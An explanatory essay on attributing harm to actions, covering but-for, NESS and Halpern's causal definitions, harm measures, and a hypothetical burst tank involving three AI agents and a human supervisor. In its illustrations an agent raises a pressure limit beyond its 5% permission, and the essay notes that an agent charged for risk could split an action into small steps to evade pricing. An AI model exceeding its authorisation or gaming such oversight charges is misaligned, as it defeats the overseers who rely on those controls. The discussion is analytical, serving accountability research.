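# Attributing a catastrophe to the responsible action when harms are delayed or jointly caused

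## What it means to attribute a harm to an action

Attribution is the finding that a particular action caused, or is responsible for, a particular harm. Courts attribute injuries to decide who must pay for them. Accident investigators do it to explain crashes, and engineers do it when a machine breaks. People who run AI systems, and sometimes the systems themselves, now have to do it after disasters to which several programs and several people contributed. They have to decide which of the actions that came before the harm to forbid, correct or charge for.

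A harm usually has many candidate causes. Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility*, an introduction for general readers, starts with the example of a plastic bottle on a beach. A factory made the bottle, a shop stocked it, somebody bought it and threw it away, no waste service collected it, and a river carried it out to sea. Removing almost any of these steps would have kept the bottle off the beach. But few people would hold the shop and the litterer equally responsible, so listing the causes is not enough to assign responsibility.

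### General and actual causation

Attributing a harm to an action is always a claim about actual causation, which concerns a single event. An example is the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. General causation is a tendency of one kind of event to produce another. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example.

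Good evidence that an exposure causes a disease can leave open whether it caused a particular person's illness. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written to help judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) describe the studies that Richard Doll and Bradford Hill published in the 1950s. People who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. About nine in ten of those smokers' lung cancer deaths were therefore in excess of the nonsmokers' rate, but the rates do not show which deaths those were. Green and colleagues conclude that epidemiology cannot determine from group studies what made one plaintiff ill, although courts do use the studies for that purpose.

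Investigators have to reason in the other direction, from a single event to a kind of action. They may find that one change to one setting caused one explosion, but a rule meant to prevent the next explosion covers changes of that kind. So does a learned constraint, a restriction that a system infers from experience or feedback instead of being given.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

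People can agree on what caused an event and still disagree about how much responsibility each action carries, whether anyone deserves blame, and who is legally liable.

Responsibility comes in degrees, although causation is usually a yes-or-no matter. Chockler and Halpern point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that someone who votes for the winner of an election is less responsible for the result if the count was 11–0 than if it was 6–5. They measure responsibility as a number from 0 to 1, which gets smaller the more other things would have to change before the action became decisive.

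Blame is responsibility adjusted for what the agent knew, could have foreseen and was obliged to do. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a side effect that strikes people with high blood pressure. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, observes that the doctor may be fully responsible for the death but not to blame if he didn't know of the danger, though a lawyer would ask what he should have known. Responsibility and blame differ more sharply in a firing squad of ten marksmen, where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what he knows, so each of the ten has blame 1/10.

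That formula covers knowledge but leaves out duties and good reasons. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff imagines a driver who hits a parked car. The owner can demand an explanation simply because the driver hit the car, but whether the owner may also blame him depends on the explanation. The damage is justified if he swerved to avoid a small boy, but not if he swerved to avoid a snail. A steering failure excuses him only if he had looked after the car.

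Legal liability is a duty to compensate, make restitution or undergo punishment, and it can arise without blame. Duff cites an offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water. A court can convict people of this offence even if they did not know what was happening and could not reasonably have known. Duff thinks this is unjust. A person can even be liable without having caused anything. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner gives the example of employers, who are liable for their employees' wrongs whether or not they contributed to them. The owner of an animal or a machine can be liable in the same way. Lawyers say that such a person "bears the risk".

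More often, liability does require a cause, and courts look for one in two stages. They first ask whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm at all, usually by applying the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. They then ask whether the contribution was direct and substantial enough to count. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that causation is hard to establish when an AI system is involved, because so many companies and components contribute to the system.

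A party can also be at fault without causing the harm. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed method for auditing groups of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own), reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately for each party. If an agent skips a review it had a duty to carry out, but the review would have changed nothing, the audit reports that the agent breached its duty but did not cause the outcome. A report designed to name one culprit has no way to record that result. Courts must still divide up the legal liability, since that involves doctrine and discretion as well as causes.

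### What the attribution is for

Which verdict matters depends on how people intend to use it. They may want to prevent a repeat. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN civil aviation agency's standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. They may want to repair the system that failed, which means finding the defective part or instruction wherever else it occurs. Or they may want to compensate the victims, which means identifying someone who has to pay.

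These aims can pick out different actions. Suppose the brakes of a courier's van fail and the van hits a cyclist. Two years earlier, a workshop had fitted the wrong brake hose to every van in the fleet. A week before the crash, an inspector approved the van without looking at it. On the morning of the crash, the courier noticed that the pedal felt soft but drove anyway. The cyclist would have been unhurt if any one of these three things had not happened.

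People can focus on different causes here without being mistaken about any of them, because they have different purposes. Whoever repairs the fleet will look at how the hose was fitted, since all the other vans have one too. Someone trying to prevent a repeat may do better to focus on the inspector's signature, because a rule against passing vehicles unseen would also catch worn tyres and broken lights. The cyclist needs money, and probably has the simplest claim over the courier's decision to drive on, which was plainly careless and for which the employer is liable.

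The aims overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which shares its title with Gardner's essay, reports legal economists' view that liability for harm exists to give people a reason to avoid causing too much of it. On that view, compensation is mostly a way to prevent harm, and the two inquiries should tend to identify the same action. But the cyclist still has hospital bills, even when making someone pay them would deter nobody.

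### The tank case as a causal model

The van crash is easy to reason about in words because it involves only three actions in a row. Harder cases call for a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Halpern introduces the idea with a forest fire. The lightning variable is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, and the match variable is 1 if a match is dropped and 0 if not. If either is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the two values (an OR). If the wood is so wet that it needs both, the fire variable equals the smaller (an AND).

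The tank case needs both operations. Three AI agents and a human supervisor run an industrial plant that contains a pressure tank.

- On day 1 the planning agent, A, raises the tank's pressure limit.
- On day 29 the supervisor ignores an alarm and does not halt the plant.
- On day 30 agent B opens a feed valve at 9:00, and agent C opens another at 9:05. Nobody can close either valve again.
- The tank bursts at 10:00. Either flow alone would have burst it by then.

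The equation for the burst is:

burst = limit raised AND (B opens OR C opens) AND no halt

Let L be 1 if A raises the limit, let B and C each be 1 if the agent of that name opens its valve, and let H be 1 if the supervisor halts the plant. Each variable is 0 otherwise. Then burst = min(L, max(B, C), 1 − H). In the actual case, L = B = C = 1 and H = 0, so burst = 1.

That equation relies on many engineering facts, including that no combination of open valves bursts the tank under the old limit and that a halt on day 29 lasts through day 30. It leaves out clock times, so B's five-minute lead makes no difference, and a case in which the order mattered would need more variables. It also leaves out the strength of the steel, which is held fixed, like the oxygen in the forest fire, at whatever value makes the equation true.

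Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, which overrides its equation and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low directly, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still high.

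Interventions on the tank model give these results:

| Intervention | Calculation | Does the tank burst? |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, max(1, 1), 1) = 1 | Yes |
| A leaves the limit alone | min(0, max(1, 1), 1) = 0 | No |
| The supervisor halts the plant | min(1, max(1, 1), 0) = 0 | No |
| B keeps its valve shut | min(1, max(0, 1), 1) = 1 | Yes |
| C keeps its valve shut | min(1, max(1, 0), 1) = 1 | Yes |
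| B and C both keep their valves shut | min(1, max(0, 0), 1) = 0 | No |

Setting a variable is different from learning its value. Suppose B and C had both received the same production order to open their valves. An investigator who learned that B's valve had stayed shut could infer that no order was given, that C's valve had also stayed shut, and that the tank was safe. But if someone had held B's valve shut by force on day 30, C would still have followed the order and the tank would still have burst. Attribution depends on the result of the forced change, because B's action may be evidence of things it did not cause.

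*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) argues that using a causal model to look for causes is not circular, because the equations describe the results of all possible interventions, whatever actually took place. The tank equation would be just as true if nobody had opened a valve and the tank were still standing. Whether an event is an actual cause depends on both the equation and what happened.

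Raising the limit might also make a burst more likely without making it certain, which an equation of ANDs and ORs cannot express. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and put everything unmodelled into a background variable. Someone unsure about the plant can then assign probabilities to different models and backgrounds, and so give a probability that A's action was a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, although the world determines which equations are correct once the variables are chosen. Asked about the cause of a road accident, a traffic engineer might name the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. A suitable model can accommodate each answer. This goes against most of the philosophical literature, which treats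 actual causation as an objective relation. Halpern counts it as an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do, instead of about the word "cause".

He seems right about this as long as the parties can contest the model. If the tank model had no variable for the halt, no evidence could show that the supervisor's omission was a cause, and the supervisor may well be the one who draws up the model. Even the full equation bears only on causation, not on what A could have foreseen on day 1, whether the supervisor had a duty to act on the alarm, or who must pay for the tank.

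The case is hard for three reasons. First, 29 days separate A's change from the burst, and anything that happened in between could also explain it. Second, the two valves duplicate each other, so stopping B alone or C alone would not have prevented the burst, and each looks harmless under the but-for test. Third, the problem gets worse with more agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and investigating what groups of AI agents do, points out that spreading one act over redundant agents pushes the measured effect of each towards zero.

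## Describing the harm and listing the actions that might have caused it

Before testing for causation in the tank case, an investigator has to decide how to describe the harm, what to compare it with, which actions and omissions to test, and which variables to put in the model. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether an action caused the harm.

### What counts as harm

Under the usual definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is the but-for test applied to a person's welfare. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this definition to the decisions of AI systems, comparing each with a baseline decision.

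The account misses some harms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a case of preemption in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so Alice has not made him worse off and, on this account, has not harmed him. For the same reason, neither B nor C counts as having done harm in the tank case.

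The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. Suppose Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account she harmed him, though most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Anyone who keeps a list of AI failures has to distinguish harming from failing to benefit. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, counts inaction and missed opportunities as harms when they come from an agent's failure to perform its intended function, which determines what the user was entitled to expect.

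Two formal repairs appeared in 2022, and both rely on a default. Richens and colleagues use a default action. They measure harm by how much better the person would have fared under it, given everything known about what actually happened:

harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* runs over the outcomes the default action might have produced, and U is the value of an outcome to the person. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, the harm is 0 because she did the default thing. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, so the harm of keeping them is their full value. For the theft, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed (she stole nothing) and ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had left him alone. They call this path-specific harm.

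Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, meaning a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms her if it also meets a third:

- **H1:** The actual outcome is worse for her than the default utility.
- **H2:** There is an alternative action such that doing what the agent did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
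- **H3:** The alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

H2 uses "caused" in a technical sense that lets an investigator hold some facts fixed while changing the action, which allows the definition to handle preemption. H1 deals with failures to benefit. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in a country where they don't. The two cases have identical causal models and differ only in the default. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, also limits the size of the harm to what the agent could have avoided. If the customary tip is $20 but the diner could give at most $5, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, not $19.

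### Two defaults, opposite answers

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Half of those on treatment 1 would have recovered anyway, and the treatment saves 60% of the other half.

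Their model gives each patient three independent hidden traits: being robust enough to recover untreated (probability 0.5), being resistant to treatment 1 (0.4) and being allergic to treatment 2 (0.2). Suppose a doctor does nothing and the patient dies. The death shows that the patient was not robust, and there is a 0.6 chance that treatment 1 would have worked. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the formula gives these harms for a patient who died:

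| What the doctor did | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gave treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gave treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

So leaving this patient untreated did either no harm or a good deal of harm, depending on the default action. Richens and colleagues think each answer is right in some cases. The natural default is no treatment for a bystander with no duty of care, and treatment 1 for a doctor whose guidelines require it.

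Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because of cases like the one at the bottom right of the table. If the guidelines call for treatment 2 and the default is to follow them, the doctor's prescription counts as harmless even though it killed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that asking what the drug did implies comparing it with no drug, which gives 0.5. They also offer counterexamples to default utilities. For example, if a thief takes Bob's dollar and a colleague replaces it, Bob is not below any sensible default, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless.

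In their more worrying example, an officer could swim out to a drowning soldier but stays on the bank, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had gone in, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under H2, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, so the officer's staying on the bank counts as a harm, although he could not have saved the soldier. This seems a good reason not to treat every cause of a bad outcome as a harm. But path-specific harm also depends heavily on the investigator's judgment, since she chooses which facts to hold fixed, and Beckers and colleagues complain that nobody has given a principled way to choose them. Neither group offers a general method for picking the default.

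A default can also mislead when it changes from one comparison to the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
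| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that compared each new option only with its current practice could therefore switch twice and leave most of its patients worse off than with no treatment.

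Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, because these comparisons can't form a cycle. All three treatments have an average utility of 3.5, so none counts as harmful. This is a sensible way to choose a treatment, but averages can't distinguish the two treatments in the earlier example, one of which kills people who would have lived. They also don't show whether a particular patient was harmed, which we need to know for attribution.

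Disputes over real systems will often be about the default against which the outcome is compared. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose scan-reading system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human radiologist would have achieved. The hospital argues that the system is the best available policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

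One remedy is to fix the default before anything goes wrong. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging AI agents an insurance premium for every action with outside effects, based on how much riskier the action is than a safe default. The contract specifies the default in advance, so the operator cannot switch to a more favorable one after seeing the charge. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for making a payment is preparing it for approval.

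Doing nothing is often the safe default, but not always. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which describes a design for an AI system that withholds predictions likely to increase harm, assumes that withholding is the cautious option and notes that situations where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. Day 29 of the tank case is such a situation. The supervisor left the plant running, which harmed nobody if that is the default, but caused the loss of the whole tank if the default is to halt the plant when an alarm sounds.

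### Which omissions to list

If omissions can be causes, a harm has far too many causes. Philosophers often use the example of a gardener who promises to water some plants and doesn't, so the plants die. The plants would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, so both omissions are causes under the but-for test.

A failure to act usually goes on the list only if the agent had a duty to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law* explains that Anglo-American courts normally impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm, even when acting would have prevented it. They make exceptions for those who have a special status (such as a parent), undertook to help, or created the danger. The gardener, unlike the Queen, undertook to help. Courts often treat disabling a safeguard more like an act than an omission. A person who stops a lifeguard from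 reaching a swimmer may be liable for the drowning, and an agent that silenced the alarm on day 29 would belong on the list whatever its duties were.

Another filter is normality. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) suggests considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time. Similarly, if a stranger's plants die for lack of water, we can blame the gardener who promised to water them but not a monarch who also didn't, because it is normal for a gardener to keep a promise but not for a monarch to water a stranger's plants.

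But "normal" can refer to what people ought to do or to what they usually do, as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge. Suppose the supervisor had ignored the same alarm every week for a year. Filtering by frequency would then clear the supervisor because the carelessness was habitual, so it is better to filter by duty here.

Duty is a less useful filter when the aim is to prevent a repeat. If nobody at the plant had the job of checking A's settings between day 1 and day 30, no one breached a duty by not checking, and a list restricted to breaches would leave this omission out. Yet assigning someone to check may be the most useful change the plant could make. It seems better to keep such omissions on the list for causal testing, provided someone could realistically have acted, and to apply the duty filter when deciding who should pay.

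### How finely to divide an action, and how far back to go

A single action can be described in several ways, and whether it counts as a cause may depend on the description. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a homeowner with a stuck front door and a sensitive burglar alarm. Only a hard push opens the door, but any push sets off the alarm. A variable with two values, hard push or not, is enough to explain whether the door opens. Explaining the alarm as well takes three values: no push, a normal push and a hard push.

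A's change to the pressure limit may need the same treatment. Suppose A had permission to raise the limit by 5% and raised it by 20%. If a 5% rise would also have let the tank burst, the burst depended on the rise but not on the unauthorised part of it. According to *Causation in the Law*, courts occasionally and inconsistently refuse to impose liability in such cases, because the harm did not depend on the aspect of the act that made it wrongful. A model that records only whether A raised the limit cannot show this difference. It might lead the plant to forbid authorised and unauthorised changes alike, or to enforce a 5% cap that would not have prevented the burst.

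Investigators can also divide an action into steps over time. If A had raised the limit in four small steps, each might look harmless, and an agent that expected to be charged for its actions would have a reason to split them up. Chen's scheme removes this reason by charging each step for how much it increases the total risk. Let Φ(E) be the charge for a cumulative exposure of E, so that a step from E to E + ΔE is charged Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E). When the charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final exposure.

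For example, take Φ(E) = E². One step of size 4 costs 16. Four steps of size 1 cost 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, which is also 16. If the insurer priced each step as though nothing had come before it, the four would cost only 4. The last step costs seven times as much as the first only because of its place in the order, so the difference in price is not evidence that it was seven times as responsible. The totals match only if the steps fall inside one boundary, such as one company's actions of one type over a set period. Chen warns that an operator could still avoid the higher charge by moving steps to another legal entity or passing them to another agent, unless the contract links them.

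How far back the list should go depends partly on how the investigator describes the harm. A simple counterfactual theory seems to make everybody's birth a cause of their death. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this by looking at which possible outcomes are being compared. If the question is why Jones died just before his 80th birthday instead of living on, both possibilities require that he was born, so his birth can't explain the difference. Likewise, if the harm is that the tank burst on day 30 instead of staying whole, the decision to buy a tank doesn't belong on the list. But if the harm is the death of somebody who lived beside the plant, the decision to build the plant there does.

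The investigator also has to choose where the model starts, because nothing treated as background can count as a cause. Halpern notes that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well want to include oxygen, which most models of a fire take for granted. If the training that made A willing to raise limits is part of the background, the investigator can't use the tank model to identify A's developer as a cause.

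### Can an investigator choose the model to get the answer?

One objection is that an investigator can decide on a culprit and then build a model to match. Halpern and Judea Pearl, who set out their definition of actual causation in *Causes and Explanations*, concede that a model's level of detail can significantly affect the verdict.

Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the two sides have an interest in different models. To avoid a stationary car in its path, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the other car would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, to swerve or to carry on. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the swerve harmed him but did not strictly harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob's model adds a third option, to alert him. He claims he would then have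 steered round the stationary car, and if he is right, the swerve strictly harmed him.

Their disagreement is at least testable, because it depends on whether Bob could have reacted in the 8 seconds before the crash, when the manufacturer allows drivers 10. An extra variable can also correct a mistake. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects every woman without looking at her credit score. Alice has bad credit and is turned down. A man with her credit would have failed the credit check and been rejected too, and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected, so the but-for test finds that neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. If the model also records whether she failed a credit check, the investigator can hold fixed that she never did and identify her gender as the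 cause.

Still, Halpern (2014) proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that adding variables can flip a verdict between yes and no indefinitely, without changing any relations already in the model. His construction is easy to adapt to the tank case. Suppose a contractor painted the tank on day 12, which had nothing to do with the burst. Now add a variable for a corrosion inspector who never came, but who would have shut down the plant if he had come and found bare steel. If he had come, the burst would have depended on the paint. The definition Halpern was using allows tests under conditions that never occurred, so the paint job becomes a cause. Another variable can cancel this effect, a further one can restore it, and so on.

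Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a verdict deserves trust if it stays the same as the model becomes more detailed. A lawyer could fairly attack a model whose verdict would flip with one more variable. They suggest that adding detail along an existing causal path, such as a pressure reading between the valves and the burst, should not change the verdict, but adding a variable that creates a new path might. For instance, if B's flow burst the tank before C's could contribute, a variable recording this would create a path from B's valve to the effect of C's flow, and the model might then no longer count C as a cause.

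Halpern's 2014 paper also proves that adding variables cannot turn a non-cause into a cause if investigators consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened, and if it would be abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations. The inspector's visit would be abnormal, so the paint job stays off the list. However, adding variables can still remove a cause from the list. For example, suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. In a simple model, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, but it no longer is once the model also records whether any poison was neutralised. A finding that an action was a cause is therefore more provisional than a finding that it wasn't, and the accused party should have a chance to propose missing variables.

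But someone has to decide what is normal, and that choice is open to the same objection. If the plant's rules required an inspection that month, the absence of a visit was abnormal, so the paint job could become a cause again.

The other reply is to agree on the model before the accident, when nobody knows which version will suit them. Chen's contracts do this for defaults. For software errors, Halpern mentions an analysis in which the program's specification determined the variables. The weakness of an agreed model is that catastrophes often happen in ways nobody listed. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the defaults and duties in advance and let either side add variables afterwards, as long as the new variables leave the agreed equations unchanged and the investigator reports the verdict with and without them.

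Writing the choices down helps even when nobody agreed on them beforehand. The method of Urbaniak and colleagues requires the analyst to specify the probability of considering each set of candidate causes and the alternatives to test for each. An analyst could still give the supervisor's omission a probability of zero, but anyone who read the specification could see this and object.

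## Testing an action when other actions would also have been enough

Once an investigator has described the harm and built a model, she can test the actions on her list, usually starting with the but-for test. According to *Causation in the Law*, this test is appealing because it finds the actions that made a difference. If the harm would have happened without someone's action, there seems little point in punishing him for it or making a rule against what he did.

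### Where the but-for test goes wrong

In the tank case, A and the supervisor are causes under this test. B and C are not, even though they were the only agents that put anything into the tank, because either flow alone would have burst it.

The valves are a case of overdetermination, in which two or more actions each contributed to an outcome and any one of them would have been enough to cause it. A famous legal example is Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Railway (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927). A fire started by sparks from a locomotive merged with a second fire of unknown origin and destroyed Kingston's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss. Under a strict but-for test, Kingston would have recovered nothing, and if another railway had started the second fire, each company could have avoided liability by arguing that the other's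 fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

*Causation in the Law* reports that courts always impose liability when two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm on their own. Courts almost always hold a culpable person liable when the other sufficient cause was a natural event, such as an avalanche.

The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one action causes the harm before a second sufficient action can take effect. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, retell the story of a desert traveller with two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen. The other empties the canteen before he can drink, and he dies of thirst. If nobody had emptied the canteen, the poison would have killed him, and if nobody had poisoned it, he would still have died of thirst. So neither enemy is a but-for cause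 of his death, although most people would say that the one who emptied the canteen killed him. Courts hold liable only the person whose act took effect.

Sarmiento and colleagues classify the traveller's death as early preemption, because something cut off the poisoning before he died. In late preemption, only the harm itself cuts off the backup cause. Their example is a house that burns down just before a second fire reaches it. Late preemption is usually harder for an investigator to recognise. An empty canteen is evidence that the poison never worked, but nothing interfered with the second fire, so she has to find out which fire arrived first.

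One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the harm more exactly. The traveller would not have died *of thirst* if nobody had emptied his canteen. But then anything that changes the details of a harm becomes a cause of it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) discusses a forest that burned down in June but would have burned down in May without heavy rain in April. The rain explains why the fire came in June, but it would be strange to say that the rain caused the forest to burn. A more exact description also doesn't help if two fires would each have destroyed the same property at the same moment.

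Another approach is to remove the backup actions too. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) replaces the cause with an action that does nothing, checks whether another action has become the cause, and repeats this until no cause remains. In the tank case, an investigator would remove B's action, find that C's now bursts the tank, and remove that too. This is a useful way to check a finding about the cause, but it can't identify the cause. If the investigator started with the harmless paint job on day 12, she would still go on to remove B's and C's actions, and the burst would still disappear.

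### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The best-known fix in legal theory is the NESS test, under which an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The idea goes back to a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and the tort scholar Richard Wright developed it into a test in 1985.

To test whether B's action was a cause, the investigator chooses a set of things that actually happened: A raised the limit, the supervisor did not halt the plant, and B opened its valve. Together these guarantee a burst, whatever C does. Without B's action, the other two would not burst the tank, because no valve in the set would be open. B's action is therefore necessary to the set and counts as a cause. The same test, with C's valve in place of B's, shows that C's action is also a cause. A's action and the supervisor's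 inaction are necessary to both sets, so they count as causes too.

The method depends on leaving C out of B's set. B's action was necessary for that set to be sufficient, but not for the burst itself. Wright calls this weak necessity, in contrast to the strong necessity of the but-for test (Beckers 2020, *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*). The method also covers actions that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If a tank had three valves and the flow from any two would burst it, opening all three would make each one redundant. Each would still be a necessary part of a sufficient pair. Courts impose liability in cases like this too.

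American courts had long used vaguer language. In the first two Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law, the test was whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright (2001) objects in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that this phrase mixes up whether someone contributed to a harm with how far his responsibility should extend. Under the 1934 version, for instance, courts were to consider how much time had passed and whether the outcome looked "highly extraordinary" in hindsight. Related terms also confused jurors. Wright cites a study in which about a quarter of the people interviewed thought a "legal cause" was the opposite of an illegal one.

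Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts gives a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would alone have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. The words "at the same time" mean that the rule covers the merged fires in the Kingston case but not a fire that reaches a house after it has burned down.

### Does "sufficient" already mean "causes"?

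Preemption is harder for the NESS test because of the word "sufficient". Suppose conditions are sufficient whenever the harm follows from them and the laws of nature. The traveller had one canteen, its contents were deadly, and nobody can cross the desert without drinking. It follows that he would die, whether he drank or not. Without the poison this would not follow, so the test counts the poisoning as a cause, although the traveller never swallowed any poison.

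Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that the obvious way to exclude the poisoner seems to make an account of causation circular, because it requires conditions to be causally sufficient, meaning sufficient in the special way that causes are. They add that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world, in which causes guarantee their effects.

In a 2011 essay that Beckers quotes, Wright replies that causal sufficiency means that every condition of a causal law actually occurred. The law connecting poison with death includes swallowing the poison, which the traveller did not do. The law connecting lack of water with death had all its conditions met. Causal laws also run only from cause to effect, so an entry in the plant's log may prove that B opened its valve without being a cause of the opening.

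This probably does not satisfy a philosopher who hopes to explain causation without causal terms, but it should satisfy an investigator who already knows in general how poison and thirst kill and only wants to know which of them killed this man. Beckers observes that the equations in a causal model can serve as Wright's causal laws, though Wright is sceptical of such models. The circularity is then harmless because, as Halpern and Hitchcock argued for causal models in general, the equations describe what would happen under every intervention, not what did happen. But the NESS test can't settle a disagreement between investigators about the equations.

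### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern and Pearl published definitions of actual causation for causal models in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified them in 2015. In his version, an action, or a group of actions, is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** The action and the harm both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values and the action changes, the harm does not happen.
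- **AC3:** No smaller part of the group meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 requires that the harm would not have occurred if the action X had been replaced by an alternative x′ while other variables W were held at their actual values w. When W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single action that passes it is a cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

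Applied to the tank equation, burst = min(L, max(B, C), 1 − H), the definition gives these results:

| Candidate | Burst after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | min(0, max(1, 1), 1) = 0 | Cause |
| Supervisor | min(1, max(1, 1), 0) = 0 | Cause |
| B | min(1, max(0, 1), 1) = 1 | Fails AC2 |
| C | min(1, max(1, 0), 1) = 1 | Fails AC2 |
| B and C together | min(1, max(0, 0), 1) = 0 | Cause |
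| A and B together | min(0, max(0, 1), 1) = 0 | Fails AC3, since A is enough |

Holding other variables fixed at their actual values does not make B a cause on its own, because C's valve was in fact open. B and C are therefore a cause together, and each is part of a cause. Halpern has suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause", but keeping the distinction seems better here because it shows that stopping B alone would not have saved the tank.

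The 2001 and 2005 definitions made B a cause by itself because they let an investigator imagine that C's valve was shut. This freedom led to wrong results. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 definition, the loader is a cause of the death because an investigator may imagine that the second man fired and the third did not. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes the same mistake in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine. Under the 2001 definition, one failure counts as a cause of a broken lock, although it could have broken the lock only if an operator had also failed, and none had. The 2005 version corrected both examples with an extra condition. Halpern's 2015 version does not need one because it only lets an investigator hold variables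 at values they actually had.

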